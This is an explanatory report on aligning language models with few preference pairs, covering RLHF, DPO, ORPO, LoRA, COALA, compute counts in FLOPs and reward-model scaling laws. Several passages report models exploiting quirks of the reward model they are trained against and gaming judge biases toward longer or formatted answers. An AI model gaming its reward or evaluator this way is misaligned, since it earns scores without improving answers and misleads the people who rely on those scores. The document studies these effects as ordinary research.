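# Aligning Language Models with Little Preference Data: Results and Compute Costs

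## Preference data, alignment methods and how they are scored

Preference alignment adjusts a language model to give answers that people judge to be better. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict which word is likely to come next. A model with only this training may follow a question with more questions or a confident falsehood. Developers therefore usually add supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers, and then an alignment stage, which uses comparisons. In each comparison, a person or another model chooses between two answers to the same prompt.

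The best-known alignment methods use tens of thousands of these comparisons and change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Many people who want to align a model have only a few hundred comparisons, or a few from each user, and not much hardware. Researchers have been testing how much of the benefit remains with so little data and hardware, and whether methods that don't change the weights can achieve it with less computation.

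### One comparison, and who makes it

The unit of data is the preference triple, also called a preference pair: a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes an example that people wrote by hand for a test set. The prompt is a question about how the US presidential election works. In the chosen answer, the assistant apologises for not knowing and suggests a web search. This answer was chosen because it is honest. The rejected answer is a fluent account of the Electoral College that gets several numbers wrong, including the total number of electors (270 instead of 538). The scoring models that Bai and colleagues had trained on other comparisons strongly favoured the rejected answer.

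A triple records which response was preferred but not why. The election example alone fits "honest answers are better" and "short answers are better" equally well, and it takes more triples to distinguish between them. This is one reason the number of triples matters.

Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, collected the HH-RLHF dataset (HH for helpful and harmless) from crowdworkers. Workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The first batch contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The labels are noisy. When Anthropic's researchers judged a sample of the same pairs, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A method with 100,000 labels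 can average out much of that noise, but a method with 250 can average out far less.

Other datasets use AI raters, and an early example is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022). For *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts and drew four answers to each from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written rationale. Most alignment experiments use a "binarized" version, which keeps one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, cite earlier findings of mislabelled examples in this version.

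AI raters appeal largely because they cost less than human ones. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), as of 2026 a human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI preference costs less than a cent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a lower price for human work, 10 to 70 cents per pair, with each pair taking an annotator between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds to rank two long answers to a deliberately difficult query. At that pace, 250 triples take about 29 hours and 61,000 about 7,100 hours.

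AI ratings have made general-purpose preference data cheap, so the shortage is most serious where a general-purpose rater may be a poor substitute. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (Szep, Rueckert and colleagues, 2024) lists languages with little digital text and specialised domains such as medicine, law, chemistry and finance as areas that often lack data for adapting a model. The extreme case is aligning a model to a single user, because nobody else can say with authority which answers that person likes, and few people will sit through hundreds of comparisons.

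### Turning choices into scores

Most alignment methods rest on a statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

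Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability, because the formula uses only their difference.

Bai and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing their trained models' score gaps with the choices crowdworkers made. The match was very good on helpfulness data and slightly worse on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. However, the formula is limited for personal preferences because it gives each answer one score, whoever is asking. If half the users like terse replies and half like long ones, the best single score gap is zero, and a model fitted to everybody's choices learns nothing about either group.

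### RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way of using such scores. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI applied it to the language model GPT-3 in three steps.

1. *Imitation.* A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the model learned to reproduce them. This is SFT, on about 13,000 prompts.
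2. *A reward model.* The contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, to predict those rankings.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* On about 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the language model's weights to raise the scores.

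For data in pairs, the second step minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner), $y_l$ the rejected one, $r_\phi$ the reward model, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the triples. The loss is the Bradley–Terry formula put to work: it is small when the reward model gives the chosen answer a clear lead. The third step then maximises

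$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how much the probabilities they give to answers differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. Without this penalty, the model can start to generate text on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse to a few high-scoring answers.

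Bai and colleagues split their preference comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimised a language model against one of them. The two reward models gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the one held out, so the language model was by then partly exploiting quirks of the reward model it was trained against.

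RLHF works well. Contractors preferred the answers of Ouyang and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. It is also cumbersome, because it involves training several networks and generating fresh answers throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, now known as DPO. They began from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that relation for the score gives

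$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could conceivably write, which is too expensive to compute in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a triple, and in the Bradley–Terry formula it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

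$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)\big], \qquad s_w = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}, \qquad s_l = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The first fraction is the trained model's probability of writing the chosen answer divided by the frozen copy's, and the second is the same ratio for the rejected answer. Their logarithms, scaled by $\beta$, are the scores $s_w$ and $s_l$. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the scores into a probability that the chosen answer wins, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is larger when the probability is low. Before training, both fractions equal one, so the gap is zero and every triple contributes a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69.

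Each training step then makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, giving the most weight to triples that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO-based RLHF in sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

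### Weights, activations, or a choice among answers

RLHF and DPO both adjust the model's weights to fit the preferences. This requires extra compute before anyone uses the model, but generating an answer afterwards takes the same compute as it did without the training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant that needs less compute, trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights fixed.

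Researchers can also use preference data to change a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes. In activation steering, they use the triples to find how activations differ between chosen and rejected answers, then shift the activations toward those of chosen answers during generation. Turning off the shift restores the original model. Some researchers steer through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many thousands.

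Best-of-n sampling selects from the model's output without changing its computation. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Cui and colleagues did this with a reward model trained partly on UltraFeedback and reported a large improvement. The method takes extra compute on every query, since the model has to write n answers to deliver one. It also still needs preference labels to train the reward model.

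Steering and best-of-n sampling are both inference-time methods: they change what a model answers without changing its weights.

### How little is little

Szep and colleagues put the typical requirement at more than 100,000 samples for alignment by reinforcement learning, more than 10,000 for DPO and closely related methods, and fewer than 10,000 for methods that don't use a frozen reference model. Some curated collections are also small, such as the set of about 7,000 triples that Gao and colleagues used alongside UltraFeedback.

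*DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a form of sparse-feature steering. It treats the roughly 61,000 triples of binarized UltraFeedback as the full dataset. Its restricted tests cut the number of triples, N, to 250, about 0.4% of the full set, and to 100 for one model. Personalisation provides even less data, perhaps a handful of choices per user.

N counts only the triples that the alignment method receives. Wedgwood and colleagues start every method from a model already fine-tuned on HH-RLHF, so a model at N = 250 has been trained on 250 triples in addition to a good deal of earlier data about helpful conversation. Results for a method that starts from a bare pretrained model would probably differ.

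### How researchers score the results

Open-ended tasks such as "write a travel blog post" have no answer key, so most of these studies use a strong language model to grade the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) established the practice. Its benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths, coding and roleplay. Each question has a follow-up that tests whether the model can sustain a conversation. A judge can compare two answers or grade a single answer. GPT-4's judgments agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

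In AlpacaEval, the model under test and a fixed baseline model both answer 805 instructions, and the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The win rate is the average of these probabilities. A model compared with itself scores 50%. Win rates from different baselines or judges are not comparable, even when two papers both label them "AlpacaEval".

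Judges have biases that a model can exploit, and the best known is a preference for longer answers. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by inserting a reworded copy of a list the answer already contained. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model rated the padded version as better in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. Dubois and colleagues showed that length also affects scores on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. When they asked its baseline model to be concise, the model's win rate fell from 50% to 22.9%; when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%.

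To correct for this, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model's identity, the instruction's difficulty and the difference in length, then set the length difference to zero. The corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected score can still be gamed to some extent. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected score ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the requested length.

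Formatting may now bias judges more than length does. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five newer judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. A fair judge would call a tie. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 means always picking the formatted version, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 and GPT-4o 0.10. Two human annotators picked the formatted version an average of 57% of the time on a subsample of 30 pairs, while four of the five judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time. Length bias varied by judge. On pairs where one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama 3.3-70B leaned towards the longer (0.44), GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter (−0.12).

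These differences matter for the restricted-data results because Wedgwood and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark MT-Bench and a judge based on Llama 3 70B to mark AlpacaEval. Soumik tested a later Llama, but if the older model has a similar bias, a gain on AlpacaEval in those experiments is weaker evidence of better answers than a gain on MT-Bench. Wedgwood and colleagues checked for padding and found that their steered Gemma models wrote slightly shorter AlpacaEval answers than the starting models. Length is therefore unlikely to explain those models' gains, but style could, and they had no human raters to check this.

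## Counting the compute of a training run

Alignment methods differ in how many times they run a model over each text and how many of those runs include training. Researchers compare the compute each method uses by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as additions and multiplications. The count depends on the method, the size of the model and the amount of text, and anyone can calculate it before buying or renting hardware.

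### Two FLOPs per weight, and four more for training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, it multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per weight, so a model with P parameters needs about 2P FLOPs per token. This computation is called a forward pass. Answering a user or computing the probability of an existing text takes only forward passes.

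Training adds a backward pass, which computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-generation model, explains why this pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. The backward pass computes two sets of gradients for each layer. The optimizer uses the gradients for the layer's weights to update those weights, and the gradients for the layer's inputs are used to compute gradients in earlier layers. Each set takes about 2P FLOPs per token, which brings the total for a training token, including the forward pass, to about 6P.

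Both figures come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, used the same arithmetic to estimate that model's training compute.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it, so longer texts require more comparisons per token. *CWM* gives the training compute for attention as 6SdL FLOPs per token, where S is the length of the text, d the width of the model and L the number of layers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers. On a text of 2,000 tokens, attention adds about 1.6 billion FLOPs per token, or 3%, to the 48 billion from the 6P rule. Attention would equal the 6P figure at a text length of about 61,000 tokens.

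The rule is also less reliable for small models, because the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers and back, make up a larger share of the model. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that ignoring them biases the estimate. Neither problem matters much for an 8-billion-parameter model and answers of ordinary length.

### One preference triple through DPO

Suppose that the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer are each 1,000 tokens long. DPO needs the probability of each answer given the prompt, so the model reads two sequences of 2,000 tokens, with the prompt in both. The model in training spends 6P FLOPs on each of these 4,000 tokens. The frozen reference model reads the same tokens but only needs a forward pass, at 2P each:

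$$4{,}000 \times 6P + 4{,}000 \times 2P = 24{,}000P + 8{,}000P = 32{,}000P$$

Training a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per triple. One pass through 250 triples takes 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, and one pass through the 61,000 triples of binarized UltraFeedback takes 1.6 × 10¹⁹. Wedgwood and colleagues use the same count to estimate that DPO takes 3.2 times as many FLOPs as preparing their steering method.

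An A100, the NVIDIA GPU used in several of these studies, can perform at most 312 trillion FLOPs per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real training runs reach only a fraction of that peak, called hardware utilization. At 40% utilization, one A100 would process the 250 triples in about 8.5 minutes and the 61,000 in about 35 hours.

Training on so little data therefore takes little compute. At N = 250, a method that needs a quarter of DPO's compute would save about six minutes, while collecting the triples could take an annotator about 29 hours. For someone aligning one model of this size once, differences in training compute are a weak reason to prefer one method over another, and the choice should usually depend on the quality of the result.

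Compute matters more when the run has to be repeated. Making several passes through the data multiplies the compute, and so does searching for good training settings. In *InSPO*, Li, Lan and Qi (2025) tried four values of DPO's β and nine combinations of settings for a related method, SimPO. They compared the settings on 1,000 held-out examples, four times as many as a developer with 250 triples has. Personalisation is the extreme case. Training a separate 8-billion-parameter model on 250 triples for each of a million users would take about 140,000 GPU-hours.

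### Why measured times differ from the count

Li and colleagues trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for three passes over about 60,000 pairs. Each run took 8 to 12 hours on four A100s, or 32 to 48 GPU-hours. This is less than the roughly 100 GPU-hours expected from the count above, most likely because many of the texts were much shorter than 1,000 tokens. Li and colleagues also stored and reused the reference model's probabilities, which stay the same because the model is frozen. With three passes over the data, this can reduce the compute per triple from 96,000P to 80,000P.

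Padding has the opposite effect. GPUs process texts in batches, and simple training software adds blank tokens to the shorter texts until all are the same length. If a batch contains one text of 400 tokens and one of 1,600, the GPU processes 3,200 tokens, of which 1,200 are blank.

Memory is often a tighter limit than arithmetic. Training with AdamW, the usual optimizer, typically takes about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 128 GB before processing any text, while the largest A100 has 80 GB. Running the same model without training it takes about 16 GB. The optimizer adds perhaps a dozen or two operations per weight for each update, which is negligible next to the roughly three million per weight for a batch of 128 triples of the assumed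 length.

Developers have two common ways around the memory limit, and both take extra time. They can split the model across several GPUs, which then spend part of the run exchanging data. They can also use gradient checkpointing, which discards most of the activations from the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. The recomputation amounts to an extra forward pass and raises the compute per training token from 6P to about 8P.

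Text generation can also be slow because a model writes one token at a time, and the GPU has to read all the weights from memory for each one. When generating a single answer, the GPU spends most of its time waiting for data, so 2P FLOPs of generating text can take much longer than 2P FLOPs of processing existing text. Generating many answers at once helps because the GPU can use the weights for all of them each time it reads them.

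### When the model writes its own training text

DPO only reads answers that already exist. RLHF also has to train a reward model and generate new answers.

If the reward model is as large as the language model, training it takes 24,000P per triple, the same as the trained half of DPO. Reinforcement learning with PPO comes on top. PPO usually also trains a value network, which predicts the reward an answer will earn so that the algorithm can tell whether the answer did better than expected. If this network is the same size too, one sampled answer of 1,000 tokens to a prompt of 1,000 tokens costs roughly:

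- 4,000P for the language model to read the prompt and write the answer
- 4,000P for the reward model to score it
- 4,000P for the reference model to compute the probabilities in the KL penalty
- 16,000P for the value network, with 4,000P to make its predictions and 12,000P to train on the result
- 12,000P to update the language model

The total is 40,000P per answer. With one sampled answer for each triple, RLHF comes to 64,000P per triple, twice as much as DPO.

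However, the number of triples doesn't determine the compute needed to train against a reward model, because developers choose how many answers to sample. Bai and colleagues' experiment on overfitting to a reward model used more than 150,000 samples. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 150,000 samples of the assumed length would take 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about 750 times as much as DPO on 250 triples. That figure would be the same if the reward model had learned from only 250 triples. Having few triples therefore keeps compute low only for methods that train directly on them, or for developers who stop sampling early.

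Many newer systems use group-based reinforcement learning, which has no value network. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *sGPO*, count 10P per token: 2P to generate it, 2P for the reference model and 6P for the update. They use 12P in their totals to allow for overhead. A program can check the answers to their maths and science questions, but preference alignment would need a reward model to score answers, which adds 2P per token. At 12P per token, eight answers to one prompt take 192,000P, six times as much as a DPO triple.

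Some of this compute is wasted because when all the answers in a group get the same reward, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. Sudalairaj and colleagues reduced this waste by having the model answer every question eight times before training. They dropped the questions it got right more than 75% of the time and most of those it never got right, and used smaller groups for the easier questions that remained. For a 7-billion-parameter maths model, total compute fell from 22.3 to 8.9 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ FLOPs), including 1.6 for the initial test. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 14.9% to 15.8%.

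The initial test took about one GPU-hour on an H100, the newer NVIDIA GPU used, which works out to about 45% of the GPU's peak speed. Generation can therefore be efficient when a system writes thousands of answers in parallel. The selection method may not work on preference data because it relies on answers being clearly right or wrong.

### Removing the reference model

A quarter of DPO's compute goes on the frozen reference model, and several methods remove it. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, also merged preference training with SFT. They had noticed a problem with SFT on its own. When they trained a small model only on the chosen answers from HH-RLHF, the rejected answers became more likely too, because both kinds of answer are written in a similar conversational style. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) therefore adds a penalty to the SFT loss:

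$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{1 - p(y \mid x)}$$

The first term trains the model to imitate the chosen answer. The second term, weighted by λ, is small when the odds of the chosen answer are well above those of the rejected one. The probability p is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a long answer doesn't score lower merely for being long. The formula contains no reference model.

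Hong and colleagues point out that this halves the number of forward passes, from four to two per triple. Total compute falls by less, because the two backward passes remain and each takes as much compute as two forward passes. DPO's total is equivalent to eight forward passes and ORPO's to six, so compute falls from 32,000P to 24,000P. This agrees fairly well with measurements in *SimPO* (2024), which introduces another loss without a reference model and reports about 20% less run time and 10% less memory per GPU than DPO on eight H100s.

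ORPO saves more compute if it also replaces a separate SFT stage. SFT on the chosen answers takes 12,000P per triple, so SFT followed by DPO on the same data takes 44,000P. ORPO takes 45% less than that.

The evidence on quality is mixed. Hong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with ORPO on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, and it won 12.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Zephyr β, trained from the same model with SFT and DPO, won 11.0%. Li and colleagues tested published models trained from instruction-tuned versions of Mistral and Llama 3, and DPO did better on both. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.8% against ORPO's 24.5% for Mistral, and 40.3% against 28.5% for Llama 3. ORPO may be less useful when a model has already been through SFT.

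### Training only a few added weights

LoRA saves compute in the backward pass because the fixed original weights need no gradients. The backward pass must still compute gradients for each layer's inputs, which are needed to train the added matrices in earlier layers. Each training token takes about 2P FLOPs in the forward pass and 2P in the backward pass, for a total of 4P, or two-thirds of the usual 6P. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives the same figure, about 67%, and cites research by Thinking Machines Lab which found that a well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning.

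DPO with LoRA uses 16,000P of compute for the model in training and 8,000P for the reference model, 24,000P in total. ORPO with LoRA uses 16,000P, half as much as ordinary DPO.

The saving in memory is much larger. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA at rank 16 (a common setting for the size of the added matrices) trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training stores gradients and optimizer averages only for these 131,000. With LoRA, DPO also doesn't need a second copy of the model, since switching off the added matrices restores the reference model. A variant called QLoRA stores the fixed weights in fewer bits, which saves further memory but not arithmetic.

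*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) reports training times for 7-billion-parameter models trained with LoRA and QLoRA on a single 40 GB A100. DPO took 60 to 90 minutes for 11,200 triples (700 updates on 16 triples each). At that pace, 250 triples would take one to two minutes. SFT took 15 to 20 minutes for the same number of updates, so DPO took 4 to 4.5 times as long. Based on FLOPs alone, DPO would be expected to take three times as long, so FLOP ratios can differ considerably from time ratios even on the same GPU.

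### COALA: training a small network on a frozen model

COALA, the method introduced in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026), avoids the backward pass through the language model. It runs the frozen model over the preference data and records its last-layer activations, which for Llama 3.1 8B are 4,096 numbers per input. It then trains a small two-layer network, the head, on these activations to tell chosen answers from rejected ones.

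Training a neural network is normally a non-convex problem. The loss can have many low points, and the one training reaches depends on the starting weights and on settings such as the learning rate. In a convex problem, any low point is as low as the loss can go. In earlier work, Pilanci and Tolga Ergen showed how to make training a two-layer network a convex problem.

The network's first layer consists of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit is on for some training examples and off for others. Once this on–off pattern is fixed, the unit's output is a linear function of its weights. Training can then be rewritten as a convex problem over all possible patterns. There are far too many patterns to list, so COALA samples some of them.

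COALA trains the head in two phases:

1. A solver called CRONOS finds weights for both layers of the head. It splits the convex problem into simpler parts and solves them in turn, with little need for tuning.
2. COALA fixes the first layer and trains the second on a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that asks for a minimum gap between the two answers. This is a form of logistic regression, which is also convex.

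COALA is applied at inference time and never changes the language model's weights. When the model writes an answer, the head scores possible next tokens and raises the probability of those with high scores, which adds some computation to every query.

Feng and Pilanci ran COALA on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU with 24 GB of memory. The other methods needed a 40 GB A100, even with LoRA. They describe COALA as much faster to train and ORPO as the slowest method, but compare the methods in FLOPs rather than hours. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B:

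| | COALA | DPO | ORPO | SFT only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory available | 24 GB | 40 GB | 40 GB | 40 GB |
| Reported teraFLOPs (EduFeedback) | 1,805 | 10,253 | 12,353 | 2,851 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (EduFeedback) | 40.9% | 40.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (UltraFeedback) | 20.6% | 18.9% | 12.9% | 7.4% |
| MT-Bench score out of 10 (UltraFeedback) | 6.1 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
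| Share of human choices (EduFeedback) | 39.1% | 28.8% | 15.5% | 16.6% |

*The dataset in brackets is the one used for training. Source: Feng and Pilanci.*

On these figures, COALA used 17.6% of DPO's compute and matched or beat its quality. But the compute totals can't be complete, because DPO's 10,253 teraFLOPs would only be enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to process about 640,000 tokens once, or 11 tokens per training pair. The ratio between methods may still be informative, but it doesn't closely match the count used here. By that count, COALA needs only a forward pass over each answer with its prompt, or 8,000P per triple, which is a third of the compute for DPO with LoRA. Several passes over the data could explain the lower measured ratio, because COALA can store the activations and reuse them, but they wouldn't explain why ORPO's measured compute was higher than DPO's.

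The quality results on UltraFeedback also call for caution. DPO left the model with a lower MT-Bench score than SFT alone, which suggests a poor DPO run, so beating it is weaker evidence of quality. The head had also learned little from that dataset. After the first phase, it correctly distinguished chosen from rejected answers 57.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

It did better on EduFeedback, at 71.0%, but the question in that dataset is easier. Feng and Pilanci built the dataset from synthetic conversations between a student and a tutor. The chosen answer is the tutor's immediate reply, and the rejected one is a later reply from the same conversation, often to a different question. The human study had 107 participants, and the margins of error for COALA and DPO on EduFeedback overlap. COALA's lead was larger on a second task, positive film reviews, at 42.7% to 24.8%.

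Feng and Pilanci acknowledge that a head on frozen activations can use only distinctions the model already represents, and they expect it to struggle with subtle qualities such as creative style. Their smallest training set had about 6,900 pairs. With only a few hundred pairs, training a small head might overfit less than training billions of weights, but they didn't test this.

### FLOPs per triple, by method

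The table assumes texts of 1,000 tokens each, one pass over the data, and reward and value networks as large as the language model. The times are for an 8-billion-parameter model on one A100 at 40% utilization and ignore memory limits.

| Method | FLOPs per triple | Relative to DPO | Time for 250 triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| COALA (forward passes only) | 8,000P | 0.25 | 2 minutes |
| SFT on chosen answers | 12,000P | 0.38 | 3 minutes |
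| ORPO with LoRA | 16,000P | 0.5 | 4 minutes |
| DPO with LoRA | 24,000P | 0.75 | 6 minutes |
| ORPO | 24,000P | 0.75 | 6 minutes |
| DPO | 32,000P | 1 | 9 minutes |
| RLHF with PPO, one sampled answer per triple | 64,000P | 2 | 17 minutes |
| Group-based RL, eight sampled answers per triple, including reward-model training | 216,000P | 6.75 | 58 minutes |

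## What happens to trained methods when preference pairs run out

Training on 250 triples takes only minutes, but the model may end up no better than it started, or even worse. Sometimes the triples contain too little information about what people prefer, and only new triples will help. In other cases, training is too short for the model to learn what the triples contain, or so long that it memorises them. Some triples also make the model worse because they are too hard for it. These problems need different and sometimes opposite remedies, so a developer with a disappointing result has to work out the cause.

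### Reward models with too few comparisons

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a reward model's quality depends on the amount of data. They replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs.

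With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Above that number, all of them improved with more data. Training longer on the same comparisons didn't help. Four passes over them led to the same gold score as one, while a single pass over four times as much data led to a much better score.

A weak reward model does more damage when a system optimises hard against it, because the highest-scoring answers are increasingly ones that the reward model overrates. For best-of-n sampling, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gain in gold score follows

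$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gain. Quality peaks at d = a/2b and then declines. If b doubles, the peak comes at half the distance and is half as high. Reward models with less data gave lower gold scores and more over-optimisation, but a and b didn't follow a clean rule as the amount of data changed.

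Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found a simpler rule for the height of the peak in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they tried many values of n in best-of-n sampling and recorded the highest average gold score. For the smallest reward model, this peak rose almost exactly in line with the square root of log N, where N is the number of comparisons (R² = 0.992). A plain logarithm fitted about as well (0.990), and a straight line in N fitted badly (0.571). The pattern held when noise reversed about a third of the labels, close to the rate at which Anthropic's researchers disagreed with crowdworkers on HH-RLHF.

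Their theory explains this slow growth. It treats alignment as choosing the best of many answers whose true scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected best of m such answers is about σ√(2 log m) above average, and N comparisons carry information about at most 2N answers. This leads to a ceiling on the average gain:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pN)\}}$$

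Here K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. A high p means that comparisons made for one prompt are also informative about others. The formula gives these ceilings when K is large enough not to matter:

| p | Ceiling at N = 250 | Ceiling at N = 61,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5σ | 4.8σ |
| 0.01 | 1.9σ | 3.8σ |
| 0.001 | 0.9σ | 3.1σ |

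The formula also shows how much optimisation the data can support. If p is 0.01, the ceiling for 250 comparisons stops rising at a KL divergence of about 1.8, which best-of-n sampling reaches with about 15 answers. For 61,000 comparisons, it stops rising at 7.1, which takes about 3,300 answers. These numbers are only illustrative, because Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylised quantity.

Their experiments also provide little evidence about 250 triples on 250 different prompts. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons, which came from two prompts and made up a single training update. The data's composition matters as well as its size. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) builds on a framework in which learning from a limited sample depends on the margins between answers and on how well the comparisons connect them.

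### Too few updates or too many passes

DPO can fail because it makes too few updates. One pass over N triples in batches of size B gives N/B updates. With 250 triples, a batch size of 128 gives two updates and a batch size of 16 gives 16 updates. The full 61,000 triples give 477 updates at a batch size of 128.

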